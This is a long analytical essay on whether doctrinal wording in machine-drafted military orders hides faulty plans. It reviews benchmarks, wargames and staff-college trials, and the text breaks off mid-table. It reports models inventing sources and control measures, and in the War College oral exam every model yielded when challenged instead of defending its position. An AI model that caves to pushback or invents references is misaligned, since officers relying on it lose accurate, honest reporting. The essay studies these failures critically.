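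The 2024 experiments measured how people write, not whether anyone trusted what they wrote. A year earlier, the same three researchers had tested lawyers, who understood and remembered contracts in legalese less well than simplified contracts with the same meaning. Although the lawyers had mastered legalese, they gave writers no extra credit for using it. They rated the simplified contracts as equally enforceable, better in overall quality and more appropriate in style.

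*Defying Precedent*, an article on the Army's writing style for military lawyers, suggests that legalese survives anyway because lawyers see so much of it that they come to believe it is proper. This is an instructor's opinion, but the explanation does not depend on legalese impressing anyone, only on lawyers copying what they read.

Officers might prefer a plain order if shown one, as the lawyers did. The comparison works for long sentences and heavy phrasing but less well for defined terms, since replacing "seize" with a looser word would change what the battalion has to do.

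### One wrong word

Correct terms may matter mainly because they give the reader no reason for suspicion. In an invented example, trained officers draft 95% of the orders that reach a battalion, and people without staff training draft the rest. Trained officers misuse a defined term in 2% of their orders, and the others in 40%.

Suppose 95% of orders come from trained officers, who misuse a term in 2% of their orders, and the rest come from untrained drafters, who do so in 40%. An order with no misused terms then has a 97% chance of coming from a trained officer, so correct usage adds little to the reader's confidence. An order with a misused term has only a 49% chance. If the untrained drafters start using a model that misuses terms in only 2% of orders, the two rates become equal and usage no longer helps the reader judge whether the drafter was trained.

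One adjudicator told Suchan that grammatical errors led him to question the information an investigator had supplied. Others agreed that language errors made them doubt the investigator's thoroughness and intelligence, but no adjudicator reported trusting an investigator more because the grammar was correct.

A mistake could do more damage if the reader still believes that a fellow officer made it. In a 1988 study by José Marques and colleagues, Belgian students judged unlikeable Belgians more harshly than unlikeable North Africans. An officer may likewise excuse a contractor who misuses "fix" but think very poorly of a major who does.

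Here is another version of B Company's task at Harlow:

> Version E: B Company leaves Assembly Area Oak at 0200, moves on foot along Route Green and occupies Attack Position Elm not later than 0530. At 0600 B Company fixes the mill in order to let A Company seize the bridge.

In military usage a force fixes an enemy, so version E misuses the word when it has B Company fix a building. A soldier would see the slip at once and might wonder who wrote the order, while a civilian might take "fixes" to mean "repairs". But the march in version E works, because the company leaves at 0200. Version B uses "fixes" correctly but sets an impossible march. An officer who uses vocabulary to decide which order to check would check version E instead of version B.

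Models also make mistakes unlike an outsider's. McMahan and his colleagues most often see false sources like a 1994 article by a Colonel Jones in *Military Review*, an Army journal. The journal is real and the rank is plausible, but the article does not exist. A civilian trying to pass as an officer would more likely get the journal's name wrong. McMahan told Task & Purpose, "I'm paid to check it," and his team catches these inventions by looking them up.

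### Whom the reader credits

It is unclear who counts as the writer of a machine-drafted order, and therefore whom a reader would trust. Readers could credit good doctrinal prose to the model, to the staff section that forwarded the draft, or to doctrine itself. These possibilities lead to different predictions, but no experiment on orders has separated them.

If readers attribute good wording to the model, it should soon stop affecting their trust, because every current model can produce it. They would judge by experience instead, and one draft with an absurd march might damage their trust in machine drafts from every headquarters. Telling readers that a model wrote the text would affect their trust a good deal, though it is hard to predict whether trust would rise or fall. Disclosure removed laypeople's preference for ChatGPT's legal advice, but it did not reduce the specialists' trust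 in machine-written abstracts.

Readers would ordinarily credit the staff section. In large organisations, staff often write documents for other people to sign. Suchan and Dulek cite earlier research in which neither the writers nor the signers saw anything wrong with this, and the only practice anyone thought possibly unethical was signing a document without reading it. Readers used to that arrangement will treat the order as the brigade's work, whoever or whatever wrote it. The section could then earn a reputation for careful staff work from prose it did not write. It would also take the blame for version B, so it has good reason to check the march before sending the order.

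The reader may also trust an order because it follows doctrine. Richard Creed, who heads the Army's doctrine directorate, calls doctrine a "foundational language" that lets commanders and their forces communicate across levels, branches and specialities. An order in that language can seem to have the manuals' authority, much as a convoluted sentence can sound like law whoever wrote it. Labelling the draft as machine-written would then do little to change the reader's trust, because the manual is the same whether an officer or a model followed it. The reader would be relying on the manual for facts it does not contain, such as the distance from Oak to Elm.

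## How much sound planning the well-formed products contain

Good form can mislead an officer only if the plan is worse than its wording suggests. Checking this requires measuring the content separately from the form, which is difficult for a staff estimate. COA-GPT's plans could be scored in a simulated battle, but an estimate can't be run in one, and two staffs can write quite different estimates that are both sound.

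### A test that gives no marks for style

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis, the problem-defining step of planning. Each model received a packet of ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis in a real part of the world. The packets imitate what a joint staff would get, with an initiating order, an intelligence summary, lists of forces, legal annexes, running estimates and the commander's first guidance. They range from about 36,000 to about 243,000 characters.

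In one scenario, called Gulf Guardian, Russia and China have vetoed a UN resolution to protect Cuban civilians, and the US president has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast without a resolution. The staff must also prepare for regime change, but only by planning for it, and must keep it well apart from the operation to protect civilians.

The experts who wrote the packets deliberately included some unconfirmed reports and some conflicting figures from different sources, which a good brief should point out. None of the text had appeared on the public internet, so the models could not have memorised it, although they could have learned the doctrine.

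The prompt listed twelve parts of a mission analysis brief and required a heading for each, a citation to the document behind every determination, and a maximum of 3,000 words. A model that follows those instructions will produce something that looks like a mission analysis, regardless of how much of the packet it has understood.

Experts also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items, between 74 and 170 for each scenario. Most describe things a sound brief should contain. The other 157 describe mistakes, such as treating a moderate-confidence link to an Iranian proxy as confirmed. Briefs receive no credit for ordering, formatting or style, and the rules for writing items prohibited any that test the quality of the prose.

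The experts sorted the items into three tiers. A Tier 1 answer, such as the declaration of the no-fly zone, appears in a single document. For a Tier 2 answer, a planner has to combine several facts. A Tier 3 answer appears nowhere in the packet, so the planner has to infer it. One Tier 3 item is whether the brief identifies the tension between protecting Cubans now and preparing to overthrow their government.

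Each requirement is worth 9, 5 or 2 points, depending on how much its absence would damage the analysis. A wrong move costs 5 points, or 9 if it is critical. The score is then

> (points for requirements met − points for wrong moves made) ÷ points for all requirements

Suppose a scenario about the bridge at Harlow had four scoring items, which are invented here but use weights from the benchmark's worked example. A brief earns 9 points for saying that the battalion is seven hours' march away, 5 for saying that there is a ford downstream, and 2 for saying that the sun rises at 0520. It loses 9 points if it treats an unconfirmed report that the bridge is intact as fact.

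A brief that gives the march and the ford and avoids the mistake scores 14 ÷ 16, or 0.875. One that meets all three requirements but makes the mistake scores 7 ÷ 16, or 0.44, although it contains more correct information. A brief that makes the mistake and meets none of the requirements scores −0.56.

### What the models found

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did best, getting 62% of the items right, counting the wrong moves it avoided, and meeting 59% of the requirements. Its weighted score was 0.57, and Google's Gemma 4 31B had the lowest, at 0.30. The public Gemini, GPT and Grok models in the benchmark met between 36% and 55% of the requirements, but the benchmark did not test the versions on the Pentagon's portal.

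When results from sixteen of the models were pooled, the briefs met 58% of the requirements when one document stated the answer, 49% when the model had to combine facts, and 33% when it had to infer something. They did better on the most important requirements, meeting 57% of those worth 9 points and 38% of those worth 5.

The results also varied a good deal between parts of the brief:

| Part of the brief | Requirements met |
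|---|---|
| Constraints and restraints | 72% |
| Higher headquarters' mission and intent | 66% |
| Restated mission | 55% |
| Known facts | 49% |
| Risk | 46% |
| Assumptions | 42% |
| Force and resource analysis | 41% |
| Decision points and areas to watch | 38% |
| Information the commander needs before deciding | 31% |

The models did best on parts where they could take material from the packet, since an initiating order usually states what the force must and must not do. They did worst on parts that require anticipating the decisions the commander will face. The mission sentence has the most rigid form of any part, but the briefs failed almost half of its requirements.

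The 41% for forces and resources is a concern in the B Company case, because that part of the prompt asked whether the required flow of forces was feasible. That kind of question would have exposed the problem with version B's march. More reasoning made little difference when Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of five models from low to high. No score moved by more than 0.08, and GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse at high effort than at medium.

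### Omissions in a document that looks complete

The briefs failed to meet a requirement 31,882 times. The researchers searched the judge's explanations for keywords and classed about 60% of these failures as outright omissions, 8% as incomplete answers, and under 2% as incorrect or unsupported statements. The keyword search left 28% unclassified, so the share of omissions could be well above 60%.

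One of Claude Opus 5's briefs on Gulf Guardian provides an example of an omission. The operation depends on help from other countries, and a table in the packet names seven governments. The United Kingdom has a patrol in the Caribbean. Jamaica, the Dominican Republic, Colombia and Mexico offer patrols and coordination but are wary of onward migration. Trinidad and Tobago and the Bahamas would take in Cubans temporarily. The UN refugee agency would supervise, but nobody has yet settled terms, consent or capacity.

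The brief cites this passage three times. It includes a task to negotiate the partners' terms, a requirement to report on their consent, and an assumption that "willing regional partners" will share the burden. It never names the partners, and its section on known facts does not mention them, so it lost the 5 points for naming them. Another of the model's briefs on the same scenario named all seven, so it was possible to do this within the word limit.

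None of those lines would look wrong to a commander. Each is in the right section and style, and the cited passage supports it. But an officer using the brief to arrange reception for refugees needs to know which embassies to call, and should know beforehand that four of the seven governments are nervous about migration, which the word "willing" obscures.

An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because the reader has nothing to check without knowing what should have been included, and a busy reader uses an estimate to avoid reading the whole packet. The people in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments noticed fewer gaps in a bad explanation when it contained jargon. The phrase "willing regional partners" might affect an officer in the same way, but no one has tested this.

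Missing reasoning is even harder to spot than missing names. Another requirement in Gulf Guardian was to explain how protecting civilians would weaken the Cuban regime's centre of gravity, the source of its strength. The same brief listed the regime's weak points in one section and called for releasing evidence of the killings in another. It contained all the material needed to explain the link but never explained it. A commander who already understood the link might fill it in without noticing and think the staff had explained it.

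The figure of under 2% may understate the errors in the briefs, because the judge, a language model called GPT-5.6, received the brief and the items but not the packet. If a brief gave B Company the wrong departure time, the judge could detect it only if one of the experts had written an item covering that time. The benchmark is therefore much better at finding omissions than stray errors, which partly explains the ratio between the two.

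### Doubtful reports stated as facts

On the 157 items about wrong moves, the models averaged between 3.1 and 5.0 such moves per brief, about half of them critical. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, but four models met more of the requirements and scored higher.

Many of these items test whether a brief turns a doubtful report into a fact. In the section on known facts, the judge found the flagged mistake in 44% of the cases where a model could have made it, compared with 27% across the whole brief. These briefs were estimates, so the firm style of an order doesn't explain the lost doubts. The prompt told the models to distinguish assumptions sharply from facts, and the packets marked unconfirmed reports as unconfirmed. The format also had a place for these doubts, but the models still often left them out.

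The evidence on wrong moves is weaker than the evidence on omissions. The researchers compared their judge with people by having four credentialed planners independently grade 190 verdicts from the briefs. The two were about equally severe on requirements. Where the planners had a majority view, they failed 60% of the requirements and the judge failed 58%. They differed much more on wrong moves. Taken at face value, the planners' majority found the mistake in 7 of 42 verdicts, while the judge found it in 19.

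Part of that gap may come from confusing instructions. A "pass" on these items meant that the mistake was present, and the researchers later corrected thirteen items with the opposite wording. They did this before the main test, so the final counts may be more accurate than the comparison suggests. Even so, it was the judge who counted three to five wrong moves per brief, and the planners might have counted fewer.

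### Whether a staff would have done better

The score of 62% shows that the models left gaps, but not whether they did worse than a human staff would have. The planners graded briefs but wrote none of their own, because writing one takes a planning team a week or more.

A human staff would probably have left gaps too. An average scenario has about 126 items, so a 3,000-word brief has about 24 words for each. Items earn no partial credit, so a brief that named six of the seven governments would have failed that item. A sensible staff might also leave out some minor points to keep the important ones visible.

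The word limit explains part of the models' results. Without it, the average score rose by about 0.1, and Claude Opus 5 went from 0.51 to 0.70, so the models could evidently have included some of what they left out. But GPT-6 Astra's briefs tripled in length to about 7,000 words, which a commander would need time to read. The researchers also cut off anything beyond 3,000 words before grading, which removed the end of many briefs, but the two weakest parts of the table were just as weak in the briefs that stayed under the limit.

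Experts disagree about how to grade this work. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the four planners reached 0.42. The judge agreed with their majority on 78% of verdicts and disagreed with individual planners about as much as they disagreed with each other. The marks also depend on which model is the judge. On a shared set of briefs, Claude Opus 5 gave GPT-6 Astra's work 0.64 where GPT-5.6 had given it 0.53, although the ranking of the models stayed nearly the same. The ranking and the drop in scores from stated facts to inference are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

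Three of the four authors work for Scale AI, which makes Donovan, an AI system that the Army War College has used in exercises. The company has an interest in how the military judges AI, and low marks for general-purpose models could help it sell a more specialised product. The researchers have released the packets, briefs and verdicts, so others can check the grading. The benchmark also covers only one step of American joint planning and does not directly test the orders that a staff would write later.

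*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025), a preprint, compares models with officers. Two second lieutenants, two captains and two colonels analysed ten battle scenarios, as did three models that are now old. The researchers removed names, dates and places so that neither the officers nor the models could recall the battle. They compared each analysis with 30 facts about what happened and why.

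Precision is the share of a participant's scored statements that were right. Recall is the share of the 30 facts that the participant mentioned, so low recall means many omissions. These are averages over the ten scenarios:

| Participants | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Colonels | 91% | 85% |
| Captains | 91% | 85% |
| Second lieutenants | 91% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 84% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 91% | 83% |
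| DeepSeek R1 | 87% | 75% |

The colonels also left out more than they got wrong. They omitted about 15% of the facts and Claude 3.7 omitted 16%, so omission may be a normal fault of planning documents, whoever writes them. The colonels took about an hour per scenario, and Claude 3.7 about a minute.

The comparison is too weak to settle much. It involved six officers and no significance tests. The researchers ran each model five times and analysed only the fifth run, which they said was more coherent and complete than the earlier ones. They also said the runs were independent. If so, the fifth had no reason to be better, and choosing it for its quality would bias the comparison in the models' favour. The scenarios came from a wargaming website, and some of the supposedly historical battles never happened. One was a clash between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Germany in 1977, and it is unclear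 what could count as a historical fact about it.

Reviewers also rated the quality of the reasoning. They thought officers were better at judging terrain and the best model was better at tracing long chains of consequences. The models' weakness on terrain matches the trouble that Hans and colleagues had with maps. The praise for the models is harder to interpret. Reviewers admired how structured Claude 3.7's answers were and how well it simulated a debate among specialists, but the prompt had asked for that debate. The preprint also does not state that the reviewers were unaware of who wrote each answer, so some of their admiration may have been for the form, which a test of soundness should exclude.

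### A plan that ignored its resources

Officers at the Army War College have worked with a model's plan during a game, where a bad plan has consequences. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game held on 18 July 2025 in a course for the staff of theatre armies, the headquarters that run Army forces across a region. One team had Donovan, a system running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The staff at first discouraged the team from using it, but the team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

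The plan the team got back looked valid but did not account for resource limits. The players realised this about half an hour into the game, but one of them still defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team was slow to change course and nearly lost.

The fault resembles the gaps in the benchmark, where force and resource analysis was among the weaker parts. A reader who judged Donovan's plan only by its text could have approved it, because the limits it left out were in the scenario. The players caught the problem, but it took them half an hour, and the battalion at Harlow has only four hours to write its order.

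Nobody in the game compared differently worded plans, so there is no way to tell whether Donovan's language affected the team's trust. The player who deferred to the machine may have trusted computers in general. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence anecdotal.

In another exercise that month, they report, new Army strategists worked out a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. None of the students' proposals dealt with Taiwan, and Donovan never prompted them to consider it. The lead facilitator noticed the omission only because, unlike the students, he knew to look for it; he had seen student proposals stop mentioning Taiwan once it dropped out of the news.

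Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason its way to something new, because it depends on patterns in its training data. The Taiwan case doesn't establish that, because the students also missed the point, which neither the scenario nor their papers had mentioned. In the benchmark, models in 2026 met a third of the requirements whose answers appeared nowhere in the packet, which is far from reliable but still counts against so strong a claim.

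### Faster options, and how many would work

In the summer of 2025, the Air Force gave seven teams in Las Vegas two weeks to build software that matched weapons to targets. The experiment, DASH-2, was part of a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported Major General Robert Claude's statement that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. Claude also said that not all of the software's options would work.

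The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes subtle errors. In the general's example, the software recommended a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for the cloudy sky. The weapon suits the target and the recommendation looks complete. An officer who thought about the cloud would reject the option at once, but might not think about it while sorting through dozens of options.

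This is not clearly a failure of language models, although the headline calls it a hallucination. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the tools only as AI-enabled "microservices" and does not say what kind of AI they used. Any program that lacks a rule about cloud could make the same mistake. DASH-2 is useful evidence that fast machine planning can produce options with hidden faults, but not evidence about machine-drafted prose.

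The official account is also more positive than the general's. It describes the software's accuracy as comparable to human performance, but gives no separate error rate for the people. It adds that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

The Air Force did give one for the next experiment, DASH-3, in September 2025. Teams had to produce whole courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base. Henley reports in an official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of human operators' options. People typically took about 19 minutes, while the machines took less than a minute.

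Those two figures do not come from an even contest. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, explained the conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

- The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most had trained mainly for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training.
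- Everyone received about 20 pages of background beforehand. People forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure.
- The company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and narrative in the briefing material so that its software could use them.
- Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

The 97% figure also comes from the best of several tools, while the 48% figure is for people in general. A headquarters that bought one of the others could not expect the same result.

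Language models may have been involved this time. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that nobody observed hallucinations and that the team remained wary of language models not trained in military jargon. She does not say which tools, if any, used them. Officials have run further experiments in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a joint crew of Air Force and Space Force personnel. Speed and teamwork do not show how many of the options would work, so DASH-3 still offers the clearest official comparison.

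Its human figure matters as much as the machine one, because more than half of what trained operators produced under those conditions was not good enough. A machine draft with a serious fault could therefore still be better than the plan tired people would have written in the same hour, and an officer who rejected every imperfect draft might end up with something worse.

DASH-3 cannot show whether the developers had fixed the mistake about cloud, because the simulation did not fully include weather. The organisers added the effects of weather by hand, as closed airfields and delays.

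## How officers have judged machine drafts, and how the effect could be isolated

Three captains on a brigade staff in the 101st Airborne Division described for the Modern War Institute how they used a model to draft the brigade's orders at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where Army units practise against a mock enemy. Their account is some of the best evidence on how officers treat such drafts, because they had to use the orders.

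### Faults that a brigade staff caught

The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. Officers worked out the plan at the map, and a model put a transcript of the plans officer's explanation into the required format. A model also pulled tasks and deadlines out of the division's order, and the brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour of receiving the division's order.

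The captains use the term "hidden confidence" for text that is grammatical and correct in style but wrong, with nothing to mark the error. They saw incorrect unit names, inverted phase lines, invented control measures, and timings that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. A control measure is a line, point or area on the map that helps units coordinate, and a phase line is one kind.

A timing error of that size can spoil a good plan. In version A of the Harlow order, B Company leaves Oak at 0200 and has half an hour to spare. If the march takes 30 minutes longer than the staff calculated, the company still reaches Elm at 0530. If it takes an hour longer, the company arrives at 0600, when it should already be fixing the enemy platoon at the mill.

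According to the captains, the section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the model's output as validated. So these officers, at least, kept checking after seeing five correct headings. But the staff had just talked through the plan, so the chiefs, unlike most readers, knew what the order was meant to say. A battalion that received the order would have to compare it with the map and the division's order to discover that a phase line did not exist.

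The account includes no error count and no comparison with orders the same staff wrote by hand, which presumably contained some wrong unit names too. It also cannot show what the chiefs missed.

A brigade could estimate how many errors remain in a draft by having two people check it separately. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reader found half of the errors the first found, so the second reader's 10 are probably about half of the total, which would be about 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, as they would be if the draft didn't show which statements were uncertain.

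The brigade's executive officer had a model write awkward questions for a planning meeting, such as what would happen to the fire plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. Fluent mistakes do less harm in this use. A foolish question wastes a minute of the meeting, but a wrong phase line in an order can put one unit in another's line of fire.

### Longer summaries and readers outside their field

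In the brigade, specialists checked the parts of the order they knew about. Staff colleges have tried models in settings where the reader or operator knew less.

Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a two-week exercise at the Army's staff college in which 61 students played a division staff. A single officer used a model to play the corps headquarters above them and supply them with daily intelligence and guidance. The officer belonged to the Medical Service Corps and was not an expert in targeting or intelligence collection.

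The summaries rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years but averaged 20 with the model. At 400 words a page and 250 words a minute, reading time rises from about five minutes to 32, and a busy staff would have to find that time every day.

Thad Weist, the instructor who wrote the article, calls the model's guidance "high-quality" and "doctrinally grounded", but later warns that relying on such tools could produce "voluminous but shallow products". Both descriptions could fit the same 20 pages, but he reports no grading of them. The model's inventions were also less harmful in the exercise than they would be in a real headquarters. When the model generated a mass migration behind the division, it became part of the fictional war and the students had to deal with it. An invented migration in a real intelligence summary would send people to the wrong place.

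The staff also gave the model its own summaries for reference. By the third day it was predicting enemy movements five days ahead, which Weist considers the exercise's most significant discovery. The summaries could also carry an early mistake back to the model, and it would then look like an established fact from a previous report.

Another student group at the college used Claude because it had no intelligence officer. Noll and McConnell (2026), in *Designing AI Integration*, write that the group gave Claude templates, scenario documents and an instruction to use doctrinal terms. The students then gave it 40 pieces of news about the enemy and had it judge which of five courses of action the enemy was following.

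Claude gave one enemy course of action a probability of 60–65% and another 30–35%, and set out the conflicting evidence. Its report therefore included doubts that an order would normally leave out. The students thought Claude gave too little weight to the enemy's bridging equipment, but let it continue so that they could see whether later evidence supported their view. Noll and McConnell do not report which course the enemy had chosen, or count the model's errors. Still, the students were clearly willing to dispute a report written in correct doctrinal language, even on a subject for which their group had no specialist.

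The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model in four of its five planning exercises in 2024–25. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) draws on student surveys and the vendor's record of how often the students used the tool. They used it most in the early steps, especially mission analysis, and used it more when working outside their own fields. An Army artillery officer said he was much keener on it when he had to act as a logistics or information planner. In the last exercise, where many students worked in their own specialities, they often found its answers redundant.

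This pattern is worrying because knowledge of a subject seems to be the best protection against empty technical language. The artillery officer used the model for the subjects on which he was least able to judge its answers. But Chapa and Cantu measured use and opinions, not mistakes, and the officer may have checked everything with a logistician. The students who kept using the tool in later steps reported better answers, but the less satisfied students may have stopped using it by then.

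The Army's staff college has also tried models in wargames. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises an experiment there in which participants with AI identified substantially more risks and branches (alternative plans for when events change), though people still had to catch false statements and planning errors. The added risks are useful if they are real, but padding would also raise the count.

### An examination that graded communication

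In February and March 2026, the Army War College gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the oral examination that its senior officers take, and all four passed (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026, *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*). Eight examiners on three panels questioned them by voice. On a scale where an A is 4.0 and a B-plus about 3.3, Claude averaged 3.98 and the others between 3.28 and 3.38.

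Communication is one of three equally weighted grades, alongside strategic thinking and integration of course concepts. Its top mark is for someone who "elegantly articulates complex ideas clearly, concisely, and confidently". The college has good reason to grade communication, since its graduates will brief generals and ministers. But raising that grade from B to A adds a third of a point to the average even if the ideas are no better, so the overall grade is a poor measure of how sound the ideas are.

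Good delivery may also have raised the other two grades. Claude averaged 4.00 for integration, 4.00 for strategic thinking and 3.94 for communication. The averages could be this close because a good general impression affected every grade, or because Claude was equally good at all three.

The examiners noticed empty vocabulary. One called ChatGPT's answers "buzzwordy" because they were correct but lacked substance, and one panel made a similar complaint about Grok. Both models still averaged about a B-plus, perhaps because the grading rules require only a "solid command of key concepts" for a B in integration. ChatGPT's lowest grade in any category was a B-minus. Students need at least a B in all three categories to pass, but Boyce and colleagues count every model as passing because its combined grade was high enough.

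The examiners learned more from follow-up questions than from the opening answers. ChatGPT cited an outdated acquisition process as current and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. When an examiner challenged Claude on a planning error, it replied, "Of course. You're right." The examiners found that all four models gave way when challenged instead of defending a position. An officer reading a written order cannot test it this way, but can question whoever signed it.

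All eight examiners knew they were grading machines, which may have affected them in different ways. One gave grades that averaged in the A range, but predicted below-average to failing grades in a survey afterwards. Boyce and colleagues suggest that future examiners should grade anonymous transcripts. That would remove the effect of knowing the source, but the models' answers would still differ in both content and style.

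### Blind comparisons

The Pentagon tried a blind comparison in 2024, during a logistics experiment called GIDE 9. One team of staff officers planned with generative AI, another used the traditional process, and the assessors did not know which team had used AI. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tested generative AI to draft supply plans in latest GIDE 9* quotes the experiment's director as saying that AI was valuable for some uses, but gives no scores. Scores would have helped a headquarters decide whether to buy the tool, but they could not have shown whether assessors were responding to the plans themselves or to how they were written, because the AI could have changed both.

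An experiment on police reports had the same limitation. The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, reproduces an account of it in which 92 expert reviewers did not know which reports involved AI. They found no reliable improvement in overall quality and rated the AI reports as less accurate, with an estimated effect that would move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Like orders, police reports are official documents that other people act on, so this is some evidence that machine-written prose does not automatically impress professionals. However, the accuracy result is statistically modest (p = 0.038), and the reviewers may have been responding to real inaccuracies in the AI reports.

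The closest precedent for separating style from content is a much older experiment with CADET, a planning program that was not a language model. Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, but the research dates from the early 2000s, when Kott, Ground and colleagues published *Toward Practical Knowledge-Based Tools for Battle Planning and Scheduling* (2002) on the subject. CADET turned a commander's rough concept into a synchronisation matrix, a table with time across the top and functions such as manoeuvre and logistics down the side.

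The researchers took five brigade-sized operations from Army exercises, for which staffs had already made matrices by hand. CADET produced its own matrices, and a retired officer lightly edited them. To hide which were which, the researchers then made a second version of every matrix without changing the plan. They standardised the terms and abbreviations in the human matrices and corrected the spelling, and they added spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms to the machine ones to make them look human.

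Nine Army and Marine officers, all majors or above, graded four matrices each without knowing who or what had made them. A 5 stood for typical quality in current practice. Kott and colleagues give the average for the two undisguised sets and for each maker overall, and the other two averages follow by arithmetic if each set had the same number of judgments:

| Who made the plan | Untidy human style | Tidy machine style |
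|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 3.9 | about 4.9 |
| CADET, with light editing | about 4.0 | 4.4 |

The tidy version scored higher in both rows, by about 1.0 and 0.4 of a point. But each average comes from only about nine judgments, and the grades had a standard deviation of about 2, so the margin of error on a difference within one row is nearly two points either way. Averaged across the two rows, the advantage is about 0.7 with a margin of about 1.3, which could easily be chance. Kott and colleagues wanted to compare CADET with human staffs, not to study style, and they reported only that they found no bias against matrices that looked computerised.

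In their comments, some judges disliked CADET's long, detailed matrices and apparently assumed that staff officers had wasted time on them. CADET had taken less than two minutes. These judges were inferring how a staff had worked from what was on the page, and they were wrong because a machine had produced the matrices.

Tidying the matrix also did not change its register, because both versions were in military shorthand. Neither version contained planted faults, so the experiment could not show whether tidiness hid a bad plan. *War in the Abstract* (2026) did vary military language, and found that war metaphors lowered the perceived credibility of science texts by 0.176 of a point on a rating scale. But an officer who writes "seize" is giving a unit a defined task, not using a metaphor as a scientist does when writing about a "war" on a disease.

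No published experiment seems to have given officers the same order in doctrinal and plain wording and recorded whether they caught its faults. The 1989 naval memo experiment came close, but it varied general writing style and planted no faults.

### The same order in different words

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could write the order for Harlow in eight versions, varying the vocabulary (doctrinal or plain), the format (five paragraphs or an ordinary memo) and the soundness (a workable plan or one with a planted fault). Each officer would receive one version at random and read it as if they had to write the battalion's own order from it. All the officers would have the same map, table of marching speeds and time limit.

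Here is a plain version of the faulty march in version B:

> Version F: B Company leaves Assembly Area Oak at 0400, walks along Route Green and is in place at Attack Position Elm by 0530. At 0600 B Company keeps the enemy platoon from leaving the mill, so that A Company can take the bridge by overwhelming force.

Version F is almost the same length as version B and has the same impossible march. It spells out the meanings of "fix" and "seize" instead of replacing them with looser words. Holding the content constant would take the same care with every sentence. As a check, officers who don't know what the study is testing could list every task, time, place and purpose in each version, and the researchers could compare the lists. Pass-or-fail items like those Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released with MA-Bench would also work as a content score, because they don't measure style.

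The memo should present the facts in the same sequence as the five-paragraph order, without the headings and numbering. Otherwise a faulty departure time might move from the middle of the page to the top, and readers might notice it because of its new position.

The 101st Airborne's list is a good source of realistic faults, including wrong unit names and invented phase lines. The researchers should also leave out some necessary content, because in the earlier experiments on explanations, technical wording made people see fewer gaps. For example, a doctrinal order might say that B Company "evacuates casualties by the most expeditious means available", while the plain version might say that the company moves its wounded as quickly as it can. The doctrinal wording sounds more like a plan, though neither version names a vehicle or a route.

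Each officer would first decide whether to use the order or return it to the brigade, and then list anything wrong with it. The officer would rate the plan and the staff that wrote it last, because a rating question might prompt a second look at the order. The two ratings should be separate, since jargon can make a writer seem more expert without making the explanation more convincing. The researchers should also record reading time, because doctrinal wording does some good if it saves an officer three minutes and the officer uses them to check the march.

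Officers might return a plain order just because it is not in the form the Army requires. To avoid counting this as good judgment, the researchers should credit an officer with catching a fault only if he or she names it. Suppose 70 out of 100 officers return the flawed plain order, but 15 of them complain only about the wording. If 50 return the doctrinal version, all because of the fault, the difference in how many officers caught it is 5 instead of 20.

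In the first run, every reader should receive the same information about the source. The researchers could attribute every order to the brigade staff, then in a later run tell half the readers that a model had drafted the orders. The drafts should not include a model's statement of its own confidence, because that could affect officers separately from the wording. Defense One (2026) reported that West Point cadets were more likely than the public to judge AI output by such indicators.

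### Misses and false alarms

An officer who returned every order would catch every fault but would also send back all the sound ones. The researchers therefore need two figures. H is the share of flawed orders that officers return, and F is the share of sound orders that they return. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, combines the two in two ways:

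> d′ = z(H) − z(F)
>
> c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.52, z(20%) is −0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. The first measure, d′, is sensitivity, or how well readers separate flawed orders from sound ones. It is 0 if they return both at the same rate. The second, c, is how far they lean towards accepting orders of any kind, and a higher value means more leniency.

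Suppose officers reading plain text return 70% of flawed orders and 20% of sound ones. The table compares this with two invented outcomes for doctrinal text:

| Text and outcome | Flawed orders returned (H) | Sound orders returned (F) | Sensitivity (d′) | Leniency (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
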